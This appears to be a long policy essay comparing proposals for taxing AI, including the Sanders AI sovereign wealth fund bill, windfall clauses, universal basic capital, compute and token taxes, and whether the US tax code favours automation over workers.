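A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would nominate the commission's members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with at most four from one party. The directors it appointed would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. The fund would hold exactly half of the votes, enough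 to block any resolution but not to pass one alone. In practice it would nearly always win, because private shareholders rarely all vote the same way.

Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would start at more than $1,000 per person. The total, $350 billion, is about 6.5% of federal revenue in fiscal 2026, far too little to replace taxes on wages.

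### Half of Anthropic

Under the bill, Anthropic would issue about 18 billion new shares to the fund, doubling its total. That estimate is based on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, when its shares closed at about $97, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the company's total value stayed the same, each share would be worth about $48.50 and the fund's half $875 billion. Someone with $10,000 of shares would be left with $5,000.

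A 5% payout on that half would be about $44 billion a year, or nearly $130 for each American. The amount would rise and fall with the share price. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above their offer price of $83, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that price the fund's half would be worth almost $1.1 trillion and would pay out $54 billion a year.

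It isn't clear where the cash for payouts would come from. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends instead, Anthropic would have to pay out twice the $44 billion, because private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share. That would be a lot for a company still building data centres. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, expect the fund to sell shares regularly and think that this need not weaken its influence. But a fund that sold 5% of its holding every year would go from owning 50% of a company to about 30% in ten years.

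### Why take shares instead of cash

Law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz designed the kind of tax that Sanders adopted. Their paper, *Sharing the Algorithm*, starts with the ways a company can postpone or avoid a tax on profits. A tax paid in shares reaches companies that make losses for years before they earn a profit. It also reaches their worldwide business, because a share in the parent company is a share in everything it owns.

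Public ownership also answers the complaint about reinvestment. An AI company that spends its whole £100 surplus on chips pays no profit tax that year, but if the chips are worth what they cost, a public half-share gains £50 in value. A later government can't shrink that gain by cutting a tax rate, though it could sell the shares. A large shareholder can also vote for the company to pay out more and reinvest less, which a tax authority can't do.

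Bearer-Friend and Polcz care about votes at least as much as money. Regulators usually act after something has gone wrong, but directors see a company's plans in advance and can object to them. The professors hope that public directors would make companies take discrimination by AI systems more seriously, and that public ownership would compensate people whose writing and images went into the models without their consent. Wilkins and Tucker likewise argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes.

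The professors did not have half of each company in mind. *Sharing the Algorithm* says they "do not envision a controlling interest", and Bearer-Friend told GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* that they had never specified a rate.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that he also wants the public to own part of the AI companies, but not 50% (Fortune, 2026). In July, OpenAI was considering giving the US government a 5% stake and hoped other AI companies would do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call the voluntary approach a mistake. They expect such deals to give the government nonvoting shares, on private terms that a later administration could undo. They are right that a negotiated gift is a weak basis for public control, but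 a government that wants only revenue may not need votes, and 5% of a very valuable company is still a lot of money.

### What Norway and Alaska do differently

Supporters of the bill point to the funds that Norway and Alaska built from oil. Norway's government puts its oil revenue into a fund that buys small stakes in thousands of companies, all of them abroad. It aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year through the ordinary budget and makes no direct payments to residents. Alaska also invests widely, but it pays residents a yearly dividend.

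That dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The Alaskan fund holds more than $89 billion, according to the official summary of the Sanders bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Paying out 5% of that would give each of Alaska's approximately 740,000 residents roughly $6,000. Alaskans receive much less because their legislature decides every year how to divide the money and spends most of it on public services. Congress would have the same choice, so the bill's $1,000 payment is what people would get if Congress spent none of the fund's money on health care or housing.

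An AI fund would differ from Norway's and Alaska's in how the state acquired the wealth. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from humanity's collective knowledge. That is a reasonable argument for some public claim on AI models, but a weaker one for taking half of a chip-maker. It would also give people in Kenya or Britain as good a claim as Americans, since the companies trained their models on everyone's writing.

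Norway's fund is also more diversified than the American fund would be. Norway invests its oil money in shares of every kind of business, so its fund can hold up when the oil price falls. The American fund would hold only AI companies, so if the AI boom ended badly, it would shrink along with tax revenue from the same industry. That would make it a poor way to save, but good insurance against the future that people worry about, where AI earns a great deal and workers earn little, because AI shares would pay most in that case.

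### Promises and personal shares

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure less demanding of companies, in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company pledges a fifth of any profit above 1% of that, or $1 trillion. It would owe nothing on a profit of $900 billion and $200 billion on a profit of $2 trillion.

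The promise costs little today, so companies might agree to it, and the money could go to people in any country, which no national tax offers. But a company that reinvested everything might report no such profit. Enforcement would also depend on courts being willing to rule against one of the richest organisations in history, and the promise would give the public no votes.

Universal basic capital gives each person a right to part of the income from capital. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec and colleagues describe a version proposed by M. B. Garman. Large companies would transfer part of their equity to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so moving its headquarters abroad wouldn't reduce what it owed. Countries with no AI companies of their own could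 also benefit. If the full contribution were 20% of a company's shares, a country that accounted for 5% of its sales could ask for 1%.

Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. The rule protects people who would sell too cheaply, but it also prevents holders from using the wealth to start a business or move abroad.

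### Trammell and Patel's global tax

Governments could also leave capital in private hands and tax it every year. A wealth tax takes a share of what people own, while a tax on capital income takes a share of what their wealth earns. A 2% wealth tax takes 40% of the return of a saver who earns 5% a year, but only about 13% of the return of an AI owner who earns 15%. However, a wealth tax has the advantage of reaching gains that the owner has never cashed in.

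Trammell and Patel think full automation would make such taxes necessary. Until now, they argue, inequality from saving alone has corrected itself. When the rich build more factories, each factory earns less because the number of workers is limited, and firms compete for those workers by raising wages. Robots that could run the factories without workers would remove that limit. Capital could then pile up without its return falling much, and nearly all income would go to its owners.

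Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini index, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person has everything), American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of listed shares about 0.9. Richer people also save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. The proposal for a progressive tax on capital is a response to these inequalities.

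They have since qualified this, conceding that a consumption tax could also equalise what people have to spend but arguing that capital would still end up with very few owners. So their disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is largely about whether concentrated ownership is itself a danger.

Trammell and Patel also admit that the tax would do more damage in an automated economy than it does today, because less saving would permanently slow growth. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because much of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend in old age, and taxing it discourages saving less.

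The harder problem is capital flight. An investor might have £100 of machines in each of two countries, one of which then raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing machines in place but puts all new profit into the other country. At a 5% return, the other country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised taxes after a little over eight years. At the 100% return that Trammell and Patel consider possible under full automation, this takes less than a year. Robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, so a tax haven could become a major industrial power that other states would hesitate to punish. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a global tax, though they have only faint hope that it will happen.

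### What each policy does to inequality

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares these policies in one framework. It assumes that the government shares out the revenue from each tax equally.

| Policy | Income gaps at first | Income gaps in the long run, if AI can do every essential task | Gaps in ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Narrower | Narrower | Narrower |
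| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Narrower | Narrower | Unchanged |
| Consumption tax | Somewhat narrower | Somewhat narrower | Unchanged |
| Tax on AI software, such as a token tax | Narrower, perhaps more than with a capital tax | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The token tax loses its effect as income moves from software to hardware. A capital tax keeps working because it covers the hardware.

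Of the four policies, only universal basic capital changes who owns assets. Growiec and colleagues suspect it would also last longer, because owners who pay a capital tax have a reason to hide their assets and to lobby for smaller payments to everybody else, though they call this speculative. Their framework also leaves out how the policies would change people's saving and investment, which is opponents' main concern.

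### Would anyone still invest?

A surprise tax on existing shares cannot undo past investment. It harms later investment only if people expect it to happen again, and the Sanders bill guarantees that it will, because start-ups would become subject to the tax as they grow. A start-up would owe nothing with $199 million in yearly AI sales but half of its shares with $201 million.

In the earlier example of two £100 start-ups, one fails and the other becomes worth £210. If success triggers the tax, the investors get back only £105 of the £200 they put in, instead of earning 5%. The successful company would have to be worth £420 to restore that return.

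The rule on new shares causes a similar problem for established companies. A company worth £1,000 million, half owned by the fund, might need £100 million for a data centre. If it raises the money by selling new shares, it must give the fund an equal number free. Its private shareholders then lose money unless the data centre adds at least £200 million to the company's value. If the company borrows the money or uses its own profits, the data centre needs to add only what it cost. The bill would therefore push AI companies towards debt and make paying staff in shares much more expensive.

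*Sharing the Algorithm* says any forecast of the tax's effect on investment is speculative and suggests that AI is lucrative enough to withstand the tax. That is plausible for a small stake but not for a 50% stake under these rules. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) adds that the bill would create a new regulatory regime for the industry. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect owners to argue in court that the tax is an unconstitutional taking of property. If owners won, the government would have to pay market value for the shares, which would defeat the tax's purpose.

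Analysts told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies abroad, but an existing company would find it hard to escape the bill by moving. The bill would still treat the company as American if its old shareholders held more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the US, with an exception for companies that do substantial business in their new home country. The fund's existing shares would also give it a claim on data centres that the company later built overseas, which is an advantage over a yearly tax on capital. However, the bill could do little about founders who started their next company in another country.

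A state could instead buy shares gradually at the market price. In one scenario in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, foreigners initially own 60% of a country's shares. The government charges a 30% income tax, saves much of the revenue and buys newly issued shares until it builds up a large public fund. Nobody loses property, but profits flow abroad in the meantime, and the government has to save money for many years that it could otherwise spend.

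### An owner that also regulates

Most of the companies in Norway's fund are abroad, so Norway doesn't regulate them, but the US government does regulate American AI companies. As DeHaven puts it, "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and a stake like that gives the government a reason to help the company grow. OpenAI's proposal for a 5% government stake became public days after Washington delayed one of its models, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation.

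A profit tax creates some of the same conflict, because a government that takes 25% of profits already gains when AI companies do well. A 5% stake adds only a little to that, but a 50% stake that funds a cheque to every voter makes the conflict much stronger. If a safety rule cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the fund would lose $87.5 billion, and payments would shrink the next year. The bill forbids the fund to bail out failing AI companies and protects public directors who put safety ahead of profit, but Congress would still both write the safety laws and spend the payout.

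Owning half of every competitor could weaken competition too. If one AI company wins customers from another by cutting its price, an owner of half of both gains little from the switch and loses from the lower price. The bill requires the commission to promote competition and forbids it to coordinate rivals. These provisions have done little to reassure critics, as the title of the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* shows.

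### Whether shares give citizens power

Shares without votes give people income but no say in how a company develops or uses AI. The Sanders bill attaches votes to the public's shares, but seven commissioners would cast them, and citizens could influence the commissioners only by electing the president and Congress. If those elections stopped constraining the government, whoever controlled the government would also control half of the AI industry through the fund. A public stake therefore extends democratic control where democracy works, but it cannot replace democracy. The harvesting tax has the same limit because it relies on the government to pass the money on.

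Trammell and Patel say that spreading "real power" is presumably the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy, since the state could instead own everything and share out the income. That favours universal basic capital over a single public fund, if people hold their shares in their own names and can vote them. But few small shareholders vote, and the state would still have to enforce their rights.

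Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the end of work, partly because ordinary people could still cause serious harm if the state ignored them. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment on their essay that a state run by machines would have less to fear from such threats and a reason to treat its own population as a danger. The commenter also doubted that people would keep their capital, because AI systems would understand new kinds of assets sooner than human investors could. If that is right, a fund that holds shares in today's AI companies could own a shrinking part of the economy even if nobody took those shares away.

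## The case against special taxes on AI

Opponents of an AI tax agree that governments shouldn't single out one technology, but they disagree about how heavily to tax capital. The Tax Foundation, the Cato Institute, ITIF and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, want taxes on investment to stay low, whether a firm is buying chips or lorries. The economists Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, would tax income from capital more heavily in every industry. (This is Elena Patel, not the Dwarkesh Patel who wrote with Trammell.) An AI owner would therefore pay much more under Gordon and Patel's proposal than under the think tanks' approach.

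### Taxing the tools that firms use

Korinek and Lockwood would not tax firms' AI for now, because a tax would push firms towards more expensive ways of producing. Michel (2026), writing for Cato in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, adds that such a tax builds up as a product passes from firm to firm.

A tax on every sale of an AI service would give large AI developers an advantage over small companies that build on their models, even if it is meant to spread power more widely. Suppose the tax is 10%. A model developer sells £50 of tokens to a software company, which pays £55 with tax. The software company adds £50 of its own costs and sells a legal assistant to a law firm for £105 plus tax, or £115.50. Without the tax, the assistant would cost £100. If one company had built both the model and the assistant, the law firm would pay £110 with tax.

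Higher prices would also slow the adoption of AI. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) notes that the Congressional Budget Office projects productivity growth of 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas growth often exceeded 3% in the 1960s. Over ten years, 1.4% growth adds 15% to what a worker produces in an hour, and 3% adds 34%. The difference is large, but ITIF doesn't estimate how much of it a tax at any particular rate would prevent.

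Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, asks whether the best tax on computing might be negative, meaning a subsidy. A firm that learns to make better chips, or finds a new use for AI, also helps others that paid nothing for it. Albrecht does not recommend a subsidy, because nobody knows how large these benefits are.

Michel and Albrecht both expect workers to bear much of the cost of such taxes, since investors would buy fewer of the tools that make workers productive. Michel cites a review suggesting that 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%. That can't be true in general, because doubling capital per worker would then multiply wages by eight. More capital could still plausibly raise wages for people who work with the machines.

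This argument is less plausible when a machine can do a person's whole job. If an AI service does an hour of a clerk's work for £15, the clerk can't charge more than £15 for that hour. A 20% tax on the service raises the limit to £18. The clerk gains, but the clerk's customers and the engineers who use AI lose. Albrecht gives easy substitution between capital and labour as one reason not to tax capital, but the tax helps this clerk because the AI service can easily replace them.

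### Deterring AI use or raising money from it

Gordon and Patel argue that an AI tax has two conflicting objectives, reducing the use of AI and raising money. If the tax sharply reduces use, little remains to tax.

The severity of the conflict depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. Suppose customers in one country buy £100 million of AI services a year, and sellers pass the whole tax on to them. With a tax rate t and an elasticity ε, use falls to (1 + t)^−ε times its old level.

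| Tax rate | Fall in use, elasticity 1.1 | Revenue | Fall in use, elasticity 4.3 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | £9 million | 34% | £7 million |
| 30% | 25% | £22 million | 68% | £10 million |
| 100% | 53% | £47 million | 95% | £5 million |

When the elasticity (ε) is above 1, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1/(ε − 1). With an elasticity of 4.3, revenue peaks at a rate of about 30%, and any higher rate deters more use but raises less money. With an elasticity of 1.1, revenue keeps rising until the rate reaches 1,000%.

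The lower elasticity has better evidence. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tentatively estimate a short-run elasticity just above one. The higher figure comes from Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, and is based on customers of the corporate-card company Ramp, whose token use grew elevenfold while prices fell 43%. But use grew for other reasons too. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found a similar pattern, with token costs halving in a year while use rose by 450% (Fortune, 2026). They attribute the growth partly to companies moving to better models and to AI agents that need more tokens for each request. A tax would raise prices without making the models worse, so use would fall by much less than Tunguz's figure implies. *State of AI* (2026) even found that demand on the model marketplace OpenRouter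 was inelastic overall, meaning that use responds less than proportionally to price.

At an elasticity of 1.1, a 100% tax would halve the use of AI and still raise £47 million, so a tax can do some of both. Gordon and Patel's point holds in a weaker form, because each further increase in the rate adds less revenue than the one before, and a government that wanted to stop most AI use could not also rely on revenue from the tax.

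They find the same conflict in specific taxes. A tax on the computing power used for training discourages the work that improves models, and there is less to tax as training becomes more efficient. A token tax applies equally to productive and wasteful uses. A tax on windfall profits wouldn't deter anyone, but such profits are hard to capture and may be years away. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a report that favours such taxes, concedes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't yet profitable and so pay no federal tax on profits.

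Token taxes also need careful wording if revenue is to be steady. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens is a 10% tax when a million tokens cost $1, but a 17.5% tax after the price falls by 43%. Setting the charge as a percentage of the price avoids this increase.

Michel objects that the revenue would be too small. In one optimistic scenario, AI spending reaches $1.4 trillion next year, and even a 100% tax on that would not cover the federal deficit. Covering the whole deficit is a very demanding test. A 10% tax on the same spending would raise $140 billion, about 2.6% of federal revenue in fiscal 2026, if all of the spending were taxable in the US and the tax didn't reduce it. That wouldn't replace taxes on wages, but it could pay for a large programme for displaced workers.

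### When one country taxes alone

AI companies can respond to a tax by building elsewhere. ITIF says Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates already attract data centres, and Albrecht expects an American compute tax to move training to Canada or the Gulf. The US would lose investment while AI advanced at nearly the same pace, which would disappoint people who wanted the tax to slow AI down.

This argument is strong against taxing data centres but weak against taxing household subscriptions. A household in Ohio would owe the same sales tax on an AI assistant whether the chips were in Ohio or Brazil, so the seller could not avoid the tax by moving them.

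A tax that adds little to AI companies' costs may also raise little revenue. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that a bill from Andrea Salinas, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million, which is small compared with the cost of its chips. The tax as a whole would raise only $1.76 billion a year.

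Opponents disagree about how easily investors would leave. The Tax Foundation warns that ending immediate deductions for data centres could drive investment overseas. Cato's Scott Lincicome thinks blocking data centres would drive it overseas, but predicts that companies would build them in the US even without any of today's subsidies. Losing a subsidy costs a company as much as a new tax of the same size, so if Lincicome is right, a modest tax wouldn't drive many data centres away.

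### Writing rules for an unknown economy

Writing for the Tax Foundation, Muresianu argues in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* against designing taxes around the most extreme forecasts. Taxing railways in the nineteenth century or inventory software in the 1980s to protect jobs would now look foolish. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* adds that even if machines come to do most work, people know too little about that economy to write its tax code today. Other research gives this some support. For example, in one model by Growiec and colleagues, the best policy switches from subsidising AI to taxing it as wages change.

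ITIF goes further and calls mass unemployment extraordinarily unlikely. It calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year for tax revenue to drop below the previous year's level, and to roughly 21% for revenue to keep falling for a decade. But this is a lenient test, because the cost of pensions and health care also rises each year, and a government can run short of money while its revenue is still growing.

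Uncertainty about AI's effects is a reason to wait only if the government can still act later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI displaces most workers. An AI tax would be worth £100 billion to the public if that happened, but would cost the economy £10 billion if it didn't. Enacting the tax now has an expected value of £12 billion (20% of £100 billion, minus 80% of £10 billion). Waiting avoids the risk of that £10 billion cost, so it is worth £20 billion if the legislature is sure to pass the tax when people need it. Waiting is worth only £10 billion if the chance of passing it by then is 50%, and acting now is better whenever that chance is below 60%.

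So the disagreement is largely about how political power will change. Ramzanali argues that governments have long used taxes to check concentrated economic and political power. Five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, but this doesn't prove political influence, because any company that buys a lot of equipment can deduct the cost. Ramzanali also cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Mass layoffs might make such taxes more popular, but that may not be enough if AI owners have by then become the main source of investment, revenue and campaign money.

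Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026) reported that more than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, called in July 2026 for urgent new policies and institutions to deal with AI's economic effects. That is an argument against doing nothing, but not necessarily for an AI tax, since governments could instead act by reforming unemployment insurance.

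A legislature can also pass a tax now that takes effect only if AI displaces workers. In August 2026, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tie the rate of a token tax to the official unemployment rate. The revenue would fund jobs in areas such as house building, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

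In the example, a law with a trigger is worth £20 billion multiplied by the chance that it survives until people need it. AI companies could lobby for repeal, but they would have to persuade Congress to pass a new law, whereas they can stop a new tax by persuading Congress to do nothing. A trigger is therefore a better answer to uncertainty than waiting or taxing immediately, provided that it responds to the right thing. Casar's trigger doesn't do so reliably, because the rate would rise in a recession unrelated to AI and could stay low if people kept their jobs at much lower wages.

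### What the opponents would do instead

Muresianu wants an American VAT to reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax. Because the VAT would cover AI services along with everything else, nobody would need to decide what counts as a robot or a token. Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum raises this problem of definition in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Muresianu would also raise the cap on what firms can deduct for training workers and change how unemployment insurance is funded.

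American employers pay different rates for unemployment insurance under a system called experience rating, which aims to discourage layoffs. Muresianu argues that it also makes firms reluctant to hire, especially people who are changing careers, and favors reducing or abolishing the system. That could help displaced workers find new jobs, but it would also weaken or remove one of the few existing charges on layoffs, making it a little cheaper to replace staff with AI. Anyone persuaded by the layoff-trap model would want to strengthen experience rating instead.

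The Tax Foundation opposes a special fund for people who lose their jobs to AI. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, point to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Few eligible people used it, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff. It is also hard to show that AI caused one, since many of the companies that announced AI layoffs were in financial trouble or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this problem because claimants don't have to show why their jobs disappeared. This is a good argument about how to spend the money, but it isn't relevant to whether an AI tax should raise it.

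Reason would keep the tax code flexible for now. If AI greatly reduced demand for labour, Reason would prefer to rely more on consumption taxes, including on households' AI services, or to change the tax on profits. Cato's Michel, who disputes that labour's share of income has fallen or that capital is undertaxed, would keep expensing and tax profits above the normal return through existing taxes. Lincicome would start by ending subsidies for data centres.

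Gordon and Patel's list would cost AI owners more. It includes higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, an end to the rule that frees heirs from income tax on gains made before the owner's death, and possibly a wealth tax. They also mention a broad consumption tax. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which federal debt, now 101% of GDP, still reaches about 126% by 2056 in the best AI scenario. If the government taxed AI's gains to capital at ordinary rates, debt would fall below today's level.

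The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) treats AI-specific taxes and public stakes as options, but it also wants to tax investors' gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs.

A tax on all capital income also discourages some investment, so Gordon and Patel's proposal faces the same trade-off between revenue and investment that they identify. Its advantage is a broader base, which allows a lower rate. Raising £100 takes a 10% tax on a base of £1,000 but only a 1% tax on a base of £10,000. If the damage per pound of base grows with the square of the rate, the broader tax does a tenth as much harm. Michel would reply that workers still bear part of the burden through lower investment.

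### If machines do most of the work

Several of these arguments fail if AI does nearly all paid work. Displacement would no longer be uncertain, and faster productivity growth would do little for wages. Training and unemployment insurance would be of little use to people unlikely to find work again. AI would not be a narrow tax base either, because it would help produce most of what people buy.

By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, the argument against taxing firms' inputs would hold as long as people consumed most of the output, though there might be exceptions even then. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts Albrecht's case for normal times but would consider a compute tax if better taxes were already raising nearly all they could and the government risked a debt spiral.

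Because automated factories could easily move abroad, Gordon and Patel's programme would become harder to carry out just as capital income became the main thing left to tax. Cato's programme retains expensing, so its tax on profits would collect little from AI companies that kept reinvesting.

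## Are workers taxed more heavily than AI, and does that cause automation?

A common argument for taxing AI is that the tax system favours machines over people. Bill Gates made this argument in August 2026, and Ramzanali lists equal taxes on labour and capital among 34 ways to tax AI. American tax rates do favour equipment and software. But for a firm that rents an AI service, the gap between taxes on workers and on AI is usually smaller than in the popular figures, and most of it comes from payroll tax. There is little evidence on whether this gap leads firms to replace people.

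### Where 25.5% and 5% come from

The commonly quoted tax rates, 25.5% on labour and 5% on equipment and software, come from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which predates ChatGPT. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo define the tax on labour as the gap between what a worker costs the employer and what the job is worth to the worker after tax. They count payroll tax at 15.3%, employer and employee halves combined, and income tax at about 10%, the average for everyone below the top 5% of earners. They also assume that workers value a dollar of untaxed benefits, such as health insurance, at only 65 cents. Counting the welfare payments that people may lose when they take a job would raise the labour rate to 33.5%.

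The tax on capital is the gap between what a firm earns on an investment and what its investors keep, and it depends on where the firm gets the money. When a corporation invests its shareholders' money, expensing (deducting the full cost of an investment immediately) exempts the normal return from profit tax, so only the tax on shareholders remains. Pension funds and other untaxed investors own most shares, which keeps that tax to an average of roughly 12% to 15%. A partnership that invests its owners' money faces an effective rate of zero. A firm that borrows can also deduct the interest, which pushes the rate slightly below zero. The average effective rate on capital was about 5% after the 2017 tax law, down from 10% earlier in the 2010s and 20% in 2000.

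The two percentages apply to different amounts, though. The labour tax applies to all of a worker's pay, while the capital tax applies only to the return on a machine after subtracting the value it loses as it ages. Suppose £100 of software loses £25 in value in a year and investors want to keep £4 after tax. The software has to earn £29.21 if the tax rate is 5% and £30.37 if it is 25.5%. In this example, taxing software at the same rate as labour would make it only about 4% more expensive to use.

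### What reform would do to jobs

Acemoglu and colleagues then simulate a switch to the tax rates that would be best for the public in their model. These are 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on capital, compared with 25.5% on labour and 10% on capital before the 2017 law. In the simulation, firms automate 4.1% fewer tasks, employment rises by 4.0%, and labour's share of income rises by 0.8 percentage points.

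The model produces a large change in jobs because the last tasks firms automate save them very little. A shop that cuts its costs by 1% with a self-checkout till adds almost nothing to the country's output, but a cashier loses a job. The Tax Foundation objects that this overlooks the useful work the cashier could do instead. The objection is only partly fair. Workers in the model can move to other tasks, but the model also assumes that employment is too low even without taxes, based on evidence that people who lose their jobs suffer lasting pay cuts of around 15%.

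The results also depend on how savers respond to tax. The less people cut back on something when a government taxes it, the more heavily the government should tax it. In the model, a 1% rise in the after-tax return increases the supply of capital by 0.65%, and a 1% rise in take-home pay increases the supply of labour by 0.7%. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick points to estimates for capital of between 6% and 14%, about ten times higher. Lawrence Katz, another commentator, thinks capital's ability to move abroad puts the true figure at the high end of the range tested in the paper, perhaps above 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the US system still favours capital when the figure is 1%, which makes the direction of their result more secure than the 4% estimate, but they did not test anything close to Zwick's numbers.

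In their model, the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised overall employment by 1.0%, at a cost of about $163,000 per job. Spending the same money on lower labour taxes would have raised it by 3.6%, at about $46,000 per job. This result supports cutting payroll tax more than it supports taxing AI.

### The 2025 law and the technology companies' tax bills

The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once only until the end of 2022. A law passed in July 2025 restored this for property put into service after 19 January 2025, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* adds that the change is permanent and that firms can also deduct research spending at once. An AI company can therefore deduct the full cost of its chips immediately, but must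 still spread the cost of the data centre building over decades. The 5% estimate is roughly current again for chips and software.

Technology companies also paid little tax in practice. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid federal income tax of 4.9% on $315 billion of US profits in 2025, according to calculations from their annual reports in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner, 2026). The average rate for 706 profitable corporations was 10.4%, the lowest ITEP has found in more than 40 years of such studies. Quartz reported that Amazon's federal tax fell from $9 billion to $1.2 billion while its profit rose 45% to $89 billion.

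The 4.9% and 5% figures are close only by coincidence, because they measure different things. The 5% estimate covers the whole life of an investment that earns a normal return. The 4.9% is one year's tax on all profits during a building boom, and some of the tax not paid that year will fall due later. Part of the $13.7 billion that Meta saved also came from tax breaks unrelated to machines. ITEP attributes $3.9 billion to research and $4.3 billion to stock options, which leaves about $5.5 billion for bonus depreciation and smaller items. These tax bills are relevant to whether AI owners pay enough, but they are very weak evidence of whether another company has a reason to replace its clerks.

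### Cato's objections

Michel, writing for Cato, disputes nearly every part of the claim that the tax code favours capital. His first objection is that labour's share of income isn't falling. After taxes and depreciation are subtracted, labour's share of US income is close to its long-run average of 69%. Acemoglu and colleagues report a fall from 63% to 56% between 1980 and 2017, but they measure only private business and do not subtract depreciation. Michel's measure is better for showing who receives the country's income, because money that replaces worn-out machines goes to neither workers nor owners. But a stable labour share doesn't settle the argument about tax, because the share could stay constant even if the tax system favoured machines.

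Michel also adds up the taxes on a shareholder. A company pays 21% on its profit, and the shareholder then pays up to 23.8% on what remains. The total is about 40%, close to the top rate on wages of 40.8%. Acemoglu and colleagues counted shareholder taxes too, but only on the 37% of corporate shares that they found American households owned directly in 2018. They assumed that the rest faced no further tax. Michel's 40% is right for a rich investor's share of an AI company's monopoly profit, if the company pays it out. The 5% is a better guide to the tax on an extra machine that only just pays for itself.

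Michel is largely right about deductions. Firms have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct a machine's price in the year they buy it treats the two equally. The exception is a machine that a firm buys with borrowed money, because the firm deducts both the price and the interest.

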